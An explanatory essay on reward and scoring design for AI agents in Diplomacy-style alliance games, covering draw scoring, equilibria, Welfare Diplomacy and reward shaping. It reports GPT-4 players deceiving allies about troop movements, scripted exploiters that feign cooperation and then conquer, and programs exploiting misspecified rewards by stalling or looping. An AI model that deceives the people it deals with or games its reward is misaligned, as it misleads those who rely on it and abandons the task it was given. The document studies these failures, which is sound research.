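# Reward functions for agents in strategy games with alliances and negotiation

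## The games, the scores and the rewards

A reward function converts events in a game into numbers, and a learning program adjusts its play to make their total as large as it can. Choosing a reward function for chess is nearly trivial, since the program can get a point for a win and nothing for a loss. The choice is hard in strategy games with alliances and negotiation, because several players compete for a single victory and none of them can win without help from the others. A program rewarded only for winning still has to learn which players to help and for how long.

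Several well-known games involve alliances and negotiation in some form. In Civilization-type games, players build rival empires over hundreds of turns, trade and sign treaties, and can win by conquest or by peaceful routes such as science. In Among Us, a crew does tasks on a spaceship while hidden impostors kill its members, and the survivors argue and vote on whom to eject. Werewolf is an older parlour game with a similar structure. A secret minority kills a villager each night, and by day the whole village, including the killers, votes on whom to execute. Diplomacy, which AI researchers have studied since the 1980s, has no teams, only alliances that the players negotiate.

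### How Diplomacy works

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954. Seven players each run one of the Great Powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres. A power may keep one unit (an army or a fleet) for each centre it controls, so a power that takes a centre from a neighbour gains a unit and the neighbour loses one. Every power starts with three centres except Russia, which starts with four. The other twelve centres are neutral, and players usually take them in the first few turns.

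A player who controls 18 centres, a bare majority, wins outright. If nobody does, the surviving players can agree to a draw, which tournaments score in different ways. For *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues collected more than 150,000 games between people, about 60% of which ended in a draw.

Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and before each turn the players negotiate, mostly in private. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) allows 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before later ones. Players may lie, and no agreement is binding, even a written one. All players then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. The game uses no dice. Researchers call the game with messages "press" and the game without them "no-press". In no-press games, players can still signal through their orders, for instance by supporting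 another player's unit without being asked.

All units have the same strength, so a unit needs another's help to win a contest. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to the same place. With one army on each side, they bounce and neither gets in. If France also orders "A Mar S A Par–Bur", its army in Marseilles stays put and supports the army from Paris, and France takes Burgundy two against one. Germany can't prevent this alone, but Italy can help by moving an army from Piedmont against Marseilles. This cuts the support even if the attack fails, so the contest is one against one again and France stays out of Burgundy.

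Germany can ask for that help in advance but has no way to guarantee it. Italy may promise the attack and then write a different order, which Germany will discover when everyone reveals their orders. The publisher, Renegade Game Studios, permits this but warns in its *Quick Start Rules* (2023) that a player who lies consistently will run out of willing allies.

Alliances also shift with the balance of power on the board. Calhamer (1975), in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, observed that many players attack whoever is strongest at the moment, so the lead changes hands quickly. Suppose four powers survive, A, B, C and D, with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres. Together they hold all 34, so each can gain centres only by taking them from another. A needs six more to win, but B, C and D have 22 units between them to A's 12, and A is unlikely to make progress while they cooperate. A's best hope is that one of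 them decides another neighbour is a better target. D has almost no chance of winning alone, so it has good reason to make itself useful to another power.

### Policies, returns and equilibria

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in the same game at once. A policy is a program's complete way of playing: for each position it gives a probability to each action, and an action in Diplomacy means a full set of orders for all of one player's units. The probabilities matter because orders are simultaneous, and a predictable player is easy to beat. After each step the player receives a reward, a number that may well be zero for most of the game. The return is the sum of those rewards, with later ones counting for slightly less. The value of a position is the return a player can expect, on average, from there onwards. For player $i$, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues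 (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a formula that comes to this when written out term by term, from the start of the game:

$$V_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i,2}+\cdots\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the ways the game might go, $r_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. (In their experiments it is 0.99, so a point a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now.) The left-hand side includes the policies of all $n$ players, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_n$, because each reward depends on the position and on what every player does there. For example, if Italy stops trying to take Marseilles, France's value will rise even if France keeps the same policy. How good a Diplomacy policy is therefore depends on who the other six players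 are, and in training those six are usually learning too, so the policy's value keeps changing.

The common way to supply the other six is self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given set of opponents; as Anthony and colleagues point out, it can be arbitrarily bad against anyone else. When each player's policy is a best response to all the others, the whole set of policies is a Nash equilibrium. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, state the condition as

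$$V_i(\pi)\ \ge\ V_i(\pi'_i,\pi_{-i})\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi'_i,$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ means the policies of everyone except $i$. In words: no player gains by changing its own policy while the rest keep theirs.

Exploitability measures how much an opponent can gain by playing specifically against a policy. Anthony and colleagues estimate it by having one such opponent play against six copies of the policy. An even share of wins would be one game in seven, about 14%. The strongest of these opponents reached a 48% win rate against the agents that Anthony and colleagues trained.

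### What a third player changes

In a constant-sum game, the players' scores always add up to the same total. Most papers call these games "zero-sum", which is equivalent because subtracting a constant from every score makes the total zero. Diplomacy's usual scoring systems are constant-sum. For example, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses one in which the seven players' scores add up to 1. In a general-sum game, the total can vary. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) presents a general-sum variant in which players earn points by disbanding their units and can all earn more by disbanding sooner.

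By the minimax theorem, each player in a two-player constant-sum game has a strategy, possibly a randomised one, that guarantees at least a fixed amount on average, whatever the opponent does. If the game is symmetric, that amount is half the total. A program that finds such a strategy can use it without knowing anything about its opponent, which is one reason self-play suits Go and poker so well.

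With three players, a Nash equilibrium can protect a player against one rival who changes strategy but not against two who coordinate. In a game that Hughes and colleagues call Matching, each of three players picks left or right. If all three agree, each gets 1/3. If one differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. Everybody picking left is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone drops from 1/3 to zero. But if two players switch together, they get 1/2 each, and the third, who still picks left, gets nothing.

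The third player could toss a coin instead. If the other two both pick left, the toss matches their choice half the time, and the third player averages 1/6. No strategy guarantees a higher average, so a safest strategy still exists, but it is worth only half an even share.

In Matching, the three players' total stayed fixed while the pair's joint share went up. Conversely, *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes how any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a dummy player whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. A three-player constant-sum game can therefore contain any difficulty of two-party bargaining. Hughes and colleagues call one such difficulty the alliance dilemma, in which two players would gain by cooperating against the rest, but temptation or fear gives each a reason not to. B and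 C face something like it at 12-10-8-4. Together they could defeat A, but whichever of them first moves its units away from their common border leaves that border open to attack.

The algorithms also lose their guarantees. Gray and colleagues choose orders with regret matching, which repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better. It converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and a few other special cases, but not in general. Their program still played well without that guarantee, averaging a score of 26.6% over 116 anonymous no-press games against people, where an even share is 14.3%. That program started from human games, whereas Bakhtin and colleagues later trained an agent by self-play with no human data. A single agent trained on human games did extremely poorly against six copies of the self-play agent, but a single copy of the self-play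 agent also underperformed against six human-trained agents. The researchers suggest that self-play can settle on an equilibrium incompatible with the way people play, which would not have hurt the agent in a two-player zero-sum game.

### Intention, score and reward

People easily confuse three things when they talk about what a game-playing program is "for". The designer's intention is the behaviour that the program's builders want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The game score is what a player receives at the end under the rules of the game or a tournament. The training reward is the number that the learning algorithm maximises.

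DipNet, the neural network that Paquette and colleagues trained first on human games and then by self-play, is a good case for seeing the gaps. Its training reward in self-play was the average of two parts. One part paid +1 for each supply centre gained and −1 for each one lost, with an update after every phase, although under the rules centres change hands only at the end of the Fall turn. The other part came at the end of the game: 34 points for an outright winner, or, in a draw, 34 points divided in proportion to centres. The official rulebook has the survivors share a draw equally. (Some tournaments do count centres.)

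In the 12-10-8-4 position, suppose A and D have been allies for years and all four powers are about to agree to a draw. Just before they do, A takes one of D's centres. The rulebook's score doesn't change, because there are still four survivors with a quarter each. Under the training reward, ignoring discounting, A's total from this point on rises from 6 to 7 and D's falls from 2 to 1. A designer who wanted a dependable ally would count the move as a failure.

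The reward is not constant-sum in the opening, because a player who takes a neutral centre gets +1 and nobody immediately gets −1. Two neighbours can therefore both gain by dividing the neutral centres peacefully.

Paquette and colleagues did care about cooperation; they proposed no-press Diplomacy as a benchmark for it. So they counted how many of an agent's support orders went to another power's unit, and how many of those made the difference between success and failure. For the network trained only on human games, 7.4% of support orders went to another power and 10.2% of those were decisive. After self-play the figures were 9.1% and 5.3%. Multiply them out and the share of all support orders that decisively helped somebody else fell from about 0.75% to about 0.48%. (For people playing no-press it is about 1.1%.)

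Playing strength hardly changed after self-play. The skill ratings were 28.1 before and 27.4 after, a difference the researchers do not regard as significant. One self-play agent among six earlier agents won 14.0% of its games, while one earlier agent among six self-play agents won 6.2%, so self-play helped by that comparison.

The reward may not have caused the loss of cooperation, since the paper reports results for only one reward and has no other to compare it with. The paper suggests that the learning method is responsible, because simple algorithms of this type also fail to learn cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player test of cooperation. The ratings alone would not have revealed the loss.

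## Rewarding the final result: victory, draws and welfare

DipNet's training reward depended on both territory and the final result. A designer can instead ignore territory and give a single reward when the game ends. The reward for a win is then easy to set, but the reward for a draw is harder, and it matters a good deal because draws are so common.

### Four ways to score a draw

Each of the four rules below gives 1 to a player who reaches 18 centres and 0 to the other six. They differ when nobody gets that far. If player $i$ finishes with $C_i$ centres, and $n$ players still have at least one, then in a draw each survivor receives:

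- victory only: $0$
- equal shares: $1/n$
- proportional shares: $C_i/\sum_j C_j$
- sum of squares: $C_i^2/\sum_j C_j^2$

Equal shares, which players also call draw-size scoring, is the official rule. Sum of squares favours large powers, since a player with twice as many centres as a neighbour gets four times the score. The victory-only rule is the only one of the four that isn't constant-sum, because it awards one point if somebody wins and none in a draw. The other three always share out exactly one point.

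Most research agents use sum of squares. Gray and colleagues (2020) scored their games this way, and so did Bakhtin and colleagues when they trained an agent from scratch in 2021. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a later agent. The 2020 and 2022 papers both make an exception for anonymous games against people, where the human host chose the scoring rule. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model to play, also reports sum-of-squares scores, along with how often the agent wins, leads in a draw, merely survives or loses everything.

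Anthony and colleagues used equal shares instead. DipNet's mixed reward used proportional shares for its draw component. None of these projects scored its agents on victory alone. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) lists Paquette and colleagues among the earlier users of sum of squares, but their own description of DipNet's scoring mentions only equal and proportional shares.

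### The same position under each rule

Take the 12-10-8-4 position again. In one continuation, A and B eliminate D, take two centres each, and the game ends in a draw. In another, A turns on B, takes two of its centres, and the game ends in a draw after that. The table gives the scores of A, B, C and D in that order. (The arithmetic is illustrative and comes from none of the papers.)

| Rule | Draw at 12-10-8-4 | A and B eliminate D: 14-12-8-0 | A takes two from B: 14-8-8-4 |
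|---|---|---|---|
| Victory only | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Equal shares | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Proportional shares | 0.353, 0.294, 0.235, 0.118 | 0.412, 0.353, 0.235, 0 | 0.412, 0.235, 0.235, 0.118 |
| Sum of squares | 0.444, 0.309, 0.198, 0.049 | 0.485, 0.356, 0.158, 0 | 0.576, 0.188, 0.188, 0.047 |

C takes no part in either event, so changes in its score show how each rule treats a bystander. When D is eliminated, C rises from 0.25 to 0.33 under equal shares, because three players now divide the point instead of four. Under proportional shares, C stays at 0.235. Under sum of squares, C falls from 0.198 to 0.158 even though it keeps all its centres. Its numerator is still 8² = 64, but the denominator grows from 324 to 404 because the squares add up to more when fewer players hold the centres. C therefore has a reason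 to help eliminate D under equal shares, but to help defend D under sum of squares.

Suppose A and B have been allies for years, and A can either take two of B's centres or stay loyal and divide all of D's centres with B. Under equal shares, betrayal gains A nothing and loyalty gains 0.083. Under proportional shares, either choice gains 0.059. Under sum of squares, betrayal gains 0.132, more than three times the 0.041 from loyalty. Sum of squares also rewards betraying a stronger ally more, because taking centres from a larger rival keeps the denominator smaller. Taking two centres from D instead of B would add only 0.094 to A's sum-of-squares score.

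Under a victory-only reward, neither event changes any player's score, though A now needs four more centres instead of six. Surviving without winning also scores the same as losing everything, so D, with almost no chance of winning, gets zero whether it holds out, is destroyed by its neighbours or hands the game to A. Paquette and colleagues observe that players fairly often combine against a leader to force a draw, but under this reward a player with no hope of winning has no reason to join in.

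The rules also determine how much risk a player should take to win. Suppose A can accept the draw at 12-10-8-4 or play on, in which case it wins with probability $p$ and otherwise gets nothing. A should play on if $p$ is larger than its share of the draw, which is 0.25 under equal shares, 0.353 under proportional shares and 0.444 under sum of squares. Under victory only, A should play on whenever $p$ is above zero. The order is reversed for D, which would need a 25% chance of winning to give up an equal share of the draw, but only about 5% to give up its sum-of-squares score.

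These figures all assume that the game stops right after the event. If it continues, B can retaliate, but the two extra centres also bring A closer to 18, which every rule rewards. Equal shares therefore removes the reward for smaller betrayals, but not for one that ends in outright victory.

### When the game stops

The formulas don't specify when to score the game. Programs may never agree to a draw, so Anthony and colleagues stopped their games after about 80 game-years and gave each of the $n$ survivors $1/n$. Under this rule, a weak player who can hold a good defensive line until the cutoff scores as much as the strongest power on the board, even if no other player would have agreed to a draw.

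*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a test harness for language models, ends its games much earlier, at the end of 1925, after 25 game-years. The model under test plays France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, and is scored for its position on that date. The researchers suggest that a later end year might separate the models better. An early end probably inflates the score of a model that takes territory quickly, because its neighbours have less time to respond.

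If the players know which turn is the last, they can also betray each other on it without retaliation. For example, if A takes two centres from B then, B has no later turn to respond, and A keeps whatever reward the scoring rule gives for the betrayal.

Discounting also changes the training reward, by making early draws worth more than late ones. With a discount factor of 0.99 per movement turn and two such turns a year, a draw agreed today is worth about 22% more to each survivor than the same draw in ten years' time, because 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82. All the survivors gain by settling early, so a game that is constant-sum in its scores is no longer constant-sum in the discounted reward. Discounting also makes the leader more willing to settle. At 12-10-8-4 under sum-of-squares scoring, the leader, A, should prefer an immediate draw to a certain win 41 years later. Few games last that long,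 so the effect is mild at 0.99. At 0.95, however, A should prefer the draw to a certain win only eight years later, so a designer who lowered the discount factor to make learning easier would also make the agent much readier to accept draws.

### A score without a winner

Under the constant-sum rules, seven players can't all do well. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues devised the variant in *Welfare Diplomacy* so that everybody could gain by cooperating and skill at cooperation would count for more than skill at deception. They also wanted it to be possible for players to fail by not agreeing on how to divide the gains.

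The map, the orders and the messages stay as they are, but the score changes. After each Winter, when players adjust their forces, every player receives Welfare Points equal to its centres minus its units. If $M_{i,t}$ is the number of units that player $i$ has after the Winter of year $t$, its final score in a game of $T$ years is

$$U_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_{i,t}-M_{i,t}\right).$$

A power with 12 centres and 12 units earns nothing that year, while the same power with three units earns nine. In the 12-10-8-4 position, the four powers together would earn 0 a year with full armies and 34 with none. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and nobody wins by reaching 18 centres. Each player tries to maximise its own total, regardless of the other players' totals.

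Language models seem to have trouble following the rule that having the most points is not the aim. In one game, GPT-4, playing Austria, noted that it had the second-highest total and expressed concern about remaining competitive with France. *DSGBench* (2025), a collection of strategy games for testing language models, reuses the variant and includes an explicit reminder of this rule in its prompt.

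### Disarmament and the threat behind it

Disbanding units earns points, but it leaves centres open to any neighbour who still has an army. The researchers show that mutual disarmament can still be a Nash equilibrium on a simplified board. Six or more players each start with one unit in one home centre. Each home centre borders a neutral one, and the neutral centres all border each other, so every player can reach every other. In the first year, each player moves into its own neutral centre. Nobody moves after that, and they all disband their units in the Winter of year $k$. If anyone deviates, the others build units and take that player's centres.

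Before year $k$, each player has two centres and one unit and earns one point a year. From year $k$ onwards it has no units and earns two. The total is

$$(k-1)+2(T-k+1)=2T-k+1.$$

In a ten-year game, disarming in the first Winter gives every player 20 points, and waiting until the last gives 11. There are many equilibria, which differ in when the players disarm. Each year of delay lowers every player's score by one point, so all the players prefer the equilibrium in which they disarm in the first Winter.

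To see why cheating fails, suppose one player keeps its unit when the others disband, and builds a second. It now has two centres and two units, so it earns no points that Winter, while each of the others earns two. Over the next year it can seize at most two more centres. If it then disbands all its units, it earns four points instead of the usual two, which only makes up for the two it missed the year before. By then the other players have built units in their home centres. In the following year they take back the centres they lost, and then they take the cheater's remaining centres.

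The exception is when the players disarm exactly two years before the end, because the punishment then arrives too late. In a ten-year game in which everyone disarms in year 8, an honest player finishes with 13 points. A cheat earns seven points in the first seven years and nothing in year 8. If it can get to four centres and one unit by the end of year 9, it earns three points that year. If it then holds the four centres and disbands its last unit in year 10, it earns four more, for a total of 14. The others would ruin it in year 11, but the game ends first. Disarming in year 9 is safe again, because the cheat can only break even in the single remaining year. So a deadline that lets A betray B without being punished can also undo a peace agreement, even when everyone is willing to enforce it.

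The other players may not be willing to punish a cheat. A player loses a point for each unit every year it stays on the board, so they might reasonably prefer to leave the punishing to their neighbours. The researchers acknowledge that their equilibria are not necessarily subgame-perfect, which means that some of the punishers might do better by not carrying out the threat. The proof also considers only one cheat at a time. As in Hughes and colleagues' Matching game, the equilibrium is not designed to prevent what two players can do by changing course together.

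Even honest players can fail to agree on how to divide the centres. The researchers add a player to the board so that two players have only one neutral centre between them. This creates two efficient equilibria, one for each way of assigning that centre. The player who goes without earns one point a year and everyone else earns two, a gap of ten points over a ten-year game. The researchers expect similar trouble in the Balkans on the real map, where Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey can all claim Serbia, Bulgaria, Rumania and Greece.

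### How language models played it

The proofs apply only to the small boards. On the full map, language models played all seven powers. The models were two versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B, all from 2023 or earlier. They received the rules in a prompt and were not trained on the score. Each game lasted ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn, and each condition had five games.

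The main measure was Nash welfare, the seventh root of the product of the seven players' points per year. Taking the root puts the result on the scale of a single player's points. Unlike an average, Nash welfare falls to zero if any one player has no points. For an upper limit, the researchers wrote a fixed policy in which six powers take five centres each, Italy takes four, and everyone disbands in the first Winter. This works out to a Nash welfare of about 4.84 points a year.

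GPT-4 had the highest welfare of the models and Claude Instant the lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than players who chose their orders at random, but many of the other models did about the same or worse. These results seem inconsistent with the paper's statement that most of its agents attain high welfare. Welfare fell sharply when the players couldn't exchange messages and tended to rise with the number of message rounds.

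The researchers also counted stolen centres, meaning centres that one player captured from another, and found a much higher rate in standard Diplomacy than in the variant. In the standard game, GPT-4 players planned attacks on third parties and regularly described their own advances as defensive. One Austria assured Russia that it was leaving Galicia as a demilitarised zone while it sent one army from there towards Ukraine and moved a second in behind it. In the five Welfare Diplomacy games that the researchers read closely, GPT-4 players took neutral centres, soon began to disband units, did not rearm and formed no alliances against anyone.

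Since the same model played both games, the contrast must come from the rules and the instructions. This is decent evidence that describing a different score to a model changes how it plays. The researchers argue that the variant also gives stronger training incentives for cooperation, but they didn't train any agents on it, and a learning algorithm that maximises Welfare Points might find strategies that a polite language model wouldn't use. GPT-4 was also rather peaceful even in the standard games, which had far less conflict than is typical between people.

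### The exploiters

High welfare among seven copies of the same trusting model doesn't say much about what happens when one player stops being trustworthy. The researchers tested this by replacing one or two of the players with exploiters. An exploiter starts out playing like the GPT-4 agent, messages included. Once the other players are down to ten units between them, or three years have passed, it switches to a policy that Anthony and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning for standard no-press Diplomacy, and starts conquering. When an exploiter has more than ten centres, or two years remain, it goes back to the GPT-4 policy, disbands and collects points on its new territory. (The researchers first tried simply prompting a language model to exploit the others, which worked much less well.)

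They defined the exploitability score as

$$E=\max_{C}\;\min_{i\in C}\big[u_i(\text{exploiting})-u_i(\text{playing normally})\big],$$

where $C$ runs over a short list of possible exploiters or pairs of exploiters, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s points per year. The minimum means that a pair counts as successful only if both members profit. The maximum picks out the country or pair for which exploitation works best.

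Even a single exploiter profited at the others' expense. Pairs conquered more of the map but scored lower because they had to share it, and nobody had designed them to work together. The exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight, because the researchers ran only one game for each set of exploiters and say their confidence intervals understate the uncertainty.

The transcripts are more informative than the scores. In one game Germany was the exploiter, and by the spring of 1905 it had captured an English home centre and built three new units. England had no units left, but said it was pleased that all the powers were respecting their non-aggression pacts. France held its one remaining army in Marseilles and wrote to Germany about their continuing peaceful coexistence. That winter Austria said it was worried about Germany's aggression, but still disbanded its last unit. In another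 game Turkey lost all its centres and concluded that it had maximised its welfare.

So the models did the first half of the equilibrium strategy, which is to disarm, but left out the punishment. An invented example shows why the punishment matters. A player who holds five centres and disarms in the first Winter earns 50 points over ten years. Suppose it then builds three units in the third Winter, so it has 12 points so far instead of 15, and fights for three years without earning anything. If it can disband in year 7 with 11 centres, it earns 11 points a year for four years and finishes with 56. If the war takes a year longer, it finishes with 45, so the other players would only have to delay the conquest by a year to make attacking worse than staying at peace. The new score penalises war, but a quick war against neighbours who never defend themselves still earns more than peace.

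Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) used the variant to study translation errors in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, with a newer open model, gemma-4-31B, playing all seven powers in four-year games. In their single-language games, messages raised Nash welfare compared with silence, and random messages did not work as well as meaningful ones. They then split the powers into two language groups and used a program to translate messages between them. In 46 cases the program turned "disarmament" into "armament". Games with more such errors had more contested provinces (a correlation of 0.34) and more failed orders (0.32), but average welfare hardly varied with them (−0.04).

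Mohammed and colleagues measured mean welfare, Nash welfare, failed orders and contested provinces. None of these measures shows whether gemma-4-31B defends itself better than GPT-4 did, so current models may or may not still have the weakness that the exploiters found in 2023.

### Is it still Diplomacy?

In an appendix, *Welfare Diplomacy* considers a smaller change to the score. The game would stop after a fixed number of turns, and each player's score would be an increasing but flattening function of its centres, such as the square root. With the square root, a power with 12 centres gains 0.28 if it takes two more and drops 0.30 if it loses two, so an even chance of either slightly lowers its expected score. The expected loss is larger for a power with four centres, which would gain 0.45 or lose 0.59. Players would therefore have good reason to take the neutral centres and then hold their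 positions.

The researchers rejected this version because it would be too easy. Players would not have to give up any protection to keep the peace, so they would not need to agree on a schedule for disarming or deter anyone from breaking it. The researchers also rejected equal shares and sum of squares, the two scoring systems used on the popular site webDiplomacy, because both are constant-sum.

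Welfare Diplomacy arguably replaces the problem instead of solving it. Standard Diplomacy is difficult because players must cooperate while competing for a single victory, and the variant removes that victory. The researchers' own comparison supports this objection. GPT-4 was almost entirely peaceful when scored by Welfare Points but deceptive under the standard score, so its good behaviour in the variant would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in the standard game. The variant also has a practical drawback. Nobody has years of experience with it, so there are no expert games to learn from, and the strongest agents for standard Diplomacy relied heavily on such games.

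The objection is weaker if it assumes that Diplomacy has one proper score. Players already choose between equal shares and sum of squares, and at 12-10-8-4 that choice decides whether C should help D or help to destroy it. Anyone who trains an agent has to pick a scoring rule, and each rule makes some alliances worth more than others. A constant-sum score is a strange choice for an agent meant to find agreements that benefit everyone, because under such a score no agreement can benefit all the players at once.

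We can still only guess how experienced players would play the variant. The researchers asked for opinions on several Diplomacy forums, from people who had not yet played it. The respondents liked the idea and expected steadier alliances. However, they thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would agree on peace early and stick to it, and they expected players to betray their allies near the end. One predicted that a player would find a defensive line no enemy could break, disband any unneeded units behind it, and collect points for the rest of the game. Such a player would score well under the variant without having to trust anyone.

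## Rewarding power: territory, pivotal position and options

A reward that arrives only at the end of the game gives a program little guidance before then, so designers often add a reward for gaining power along the way. Power can mean at least three things here. One is the resources a player holds, which in Diplomacy are centres and units. Another is a pivotal position, in which a coalition wins with the player and loses without it. A third is options, the range of goals the player could still reach. In the 12-10-8-4 position, D holds 12% of the centres and is never pivotal if centres count as votes, but it still has options because it can choose which neighbours to help.

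### Centres as votes

Political scientists measure pivotal position with voting indices, such as the Banzhaf index. A player is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would no longer have enough votes to win without that player. A player's Banzhaf index is the number of winning coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all players.

If each centre counts as one vote and the quota is 18, eight coalitions win: AB, AC, BC, ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and ABCD. Both members of each winning pair are critical. No member of ABC or ABCD is critical, because any two of A, B and C can reach 18 without the rest. In ABD, ACD and BCD, only the two larger members are critical. A, B and C are therefore critical four times each and D never is, so A, B and C each have an index of one third and D has an index of zero.

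The Shapley-Shubik index is instead based on the orders in which players can join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the pivotal player is the one who brings the total up to the quota. Of the 24 possible orders, A, B and C are each pivotal in eight.

The two indices also agree in the other positions below, though they can differ in general. (The arithmetic is illustrative. Each cell lists A, B, C and D in that order.)

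| Position | Share of centres | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| 12-10-8-4 | 35%, 29%, 24%, 12% | 33%, 33%, 33%, 0% |
| D takes one from B: 12-9-8-5 | 35%, 26%, 24%, 15% | 42%, 25%, 25%, 8% |
| A and B eliminate D: 14-12-8-0 | 41%, 35%, 24%, 0% | 33%, 33%, 33%, 0% |
| A takes two from B: 14-8-8-4 | 41%, 24%, 24%, 12% | 50%, 17%, 17%, 17% |

When D takes a centre from B, A's voting power rises from 33% to 42% although A has gained no centres. B and C now hold 17 centres together, one short of the quota, so they can no longer win without A or D. A program playing A and rewarded for voting power would therefore have a reason to help D against B, and also a strong reason to betray B directly. A gains two centres whether it divides D's territory with B or takes two centres from B, so both choices earn the same reward for territory. However, A's voting power doesn't change in the first case and rises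 by 17 percentage points in the second.

However, voting power fits Diplomacy only loosely. Two allies with 18 centres between them haven't won, because the rules require one player to hold all 18. The index also doesn't account for geography. B and C may have 18 units between them, but those units are no use against A if they are on the far side of the map. And a player with no voting power can still decide a battle. When Italy attacks Marseilles to keep France out of Burgundy, the result depends on one Italian army, however few centres Italy has.

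A better measure would identify who is pivotal in each battle. Paquette and colleagues came close to this by counting effective, or decisive, support orders, which applies the Banzhaf test to one province instead of the whole board. But they used this count only to analyse finished games, and their training reward was based on territory.

### Why designers pay for territory

Each power rarely wins outright. In the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won most often, in 7.2% of games, and Italy least often, in 3.6%. A program that chose its orders at random, as a beginner might, won none of 1,000 games against six copies of DipNet. If it had been learning from wins alone, it would have received zero reward after every game and had no way to distinguish good orders from bad ones.

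Even after a win, the program has to work out which of its many orders helped. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) describes the same difficulty in soccer, where a player gets credit only after a goal. Centres change hands from the first year and nobody can win without 18 of them, so rewarding the program for centres gives it early, relevant feedback.

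But a centre is worth having only for what it leads to. It adds to the value of a position, but under most scoring rules it is not a reward in itself. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, calls it conflation when a designer mixes the two. If $r$ is the true reward, $V^*$ the value under the best policy and $\hat r$ the reward that the designer writes down, then $\hat r$ conflates them to degree $\beta$ if, for some constants $c>0$ and $k$,

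$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V^*,\qquad 0<\beta\le 1.$$

Extra reward can be disastrous even when it goes to positions that people want the program to reach. Van Roy gives an example with three states. The program spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. To reach the goal, which gives a large reward, it has to pass through an intermediate state where it loses one point per step. After the goal, it returns to the common state and waits a long time for another chance.

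Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is worth 20 points and a round trip takes 100 steps. Going for the goal earns $(20-1)/100=0.19$ points per step. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the goal, awards one point per step there instead of deducting one. Under the written reward, the round trip earns 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1. A program that maximises the written reward therefore stays there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result possible. By Van Roy's theorem, any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. This example is extreme, so it doesn't show that rewarding territory in Diplomacy is as harmful.

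Something similar happened in a real video game, Montezuma's Revenge, in an experiment that Van Roy recounts. Researchers fitted a reward function to people's choices between clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained program climbed to the top and stopped there.

In Diplomacy, the closest equivalent would be a yearly reward for each centre held. If each centre was worth one point a year and victory was worth 34, a player with 17 centres could gain as many points by delaying its win for two years as it would from the win itself.

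The same can happen in a Civilization-type game with a running score for cities, population and technology. Suppose, in another invented example, that a designer rewards the program with the points it adds to its score each turn, plus 500 points for victory. Its empire is ten turns from winning by science, its score grows by 20 a turn, and the game has 100 turns left. Winning as soon as possible earns 200 + 500 = 700 points. Delaying the last step until the final turn earns 2,000 + 500 = 2,500, provided no rival wins first. The reward therefore favors stalling, although a designer who wanted the program to win would prefer the earlier victory.

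### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Extra rewards for intermediate steps are called shaping rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add them without changing which policies are best. One known failure of shaping rewards involved a program learning to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides on the 1999 paper).

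If a reward gave +1 for each supply centre gained and nothing for each one lost, two allies in Diplomacy could pass Serbia back and forth every year, and one of them would gain a point each time. DipNet's reward prevents this because the player who gives up the centre loses a point.

Ng and colleagues' method is to give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to add the following reward whenever the game moves from $s$ to $s'$:

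$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a game of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these rewards telescopes, because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

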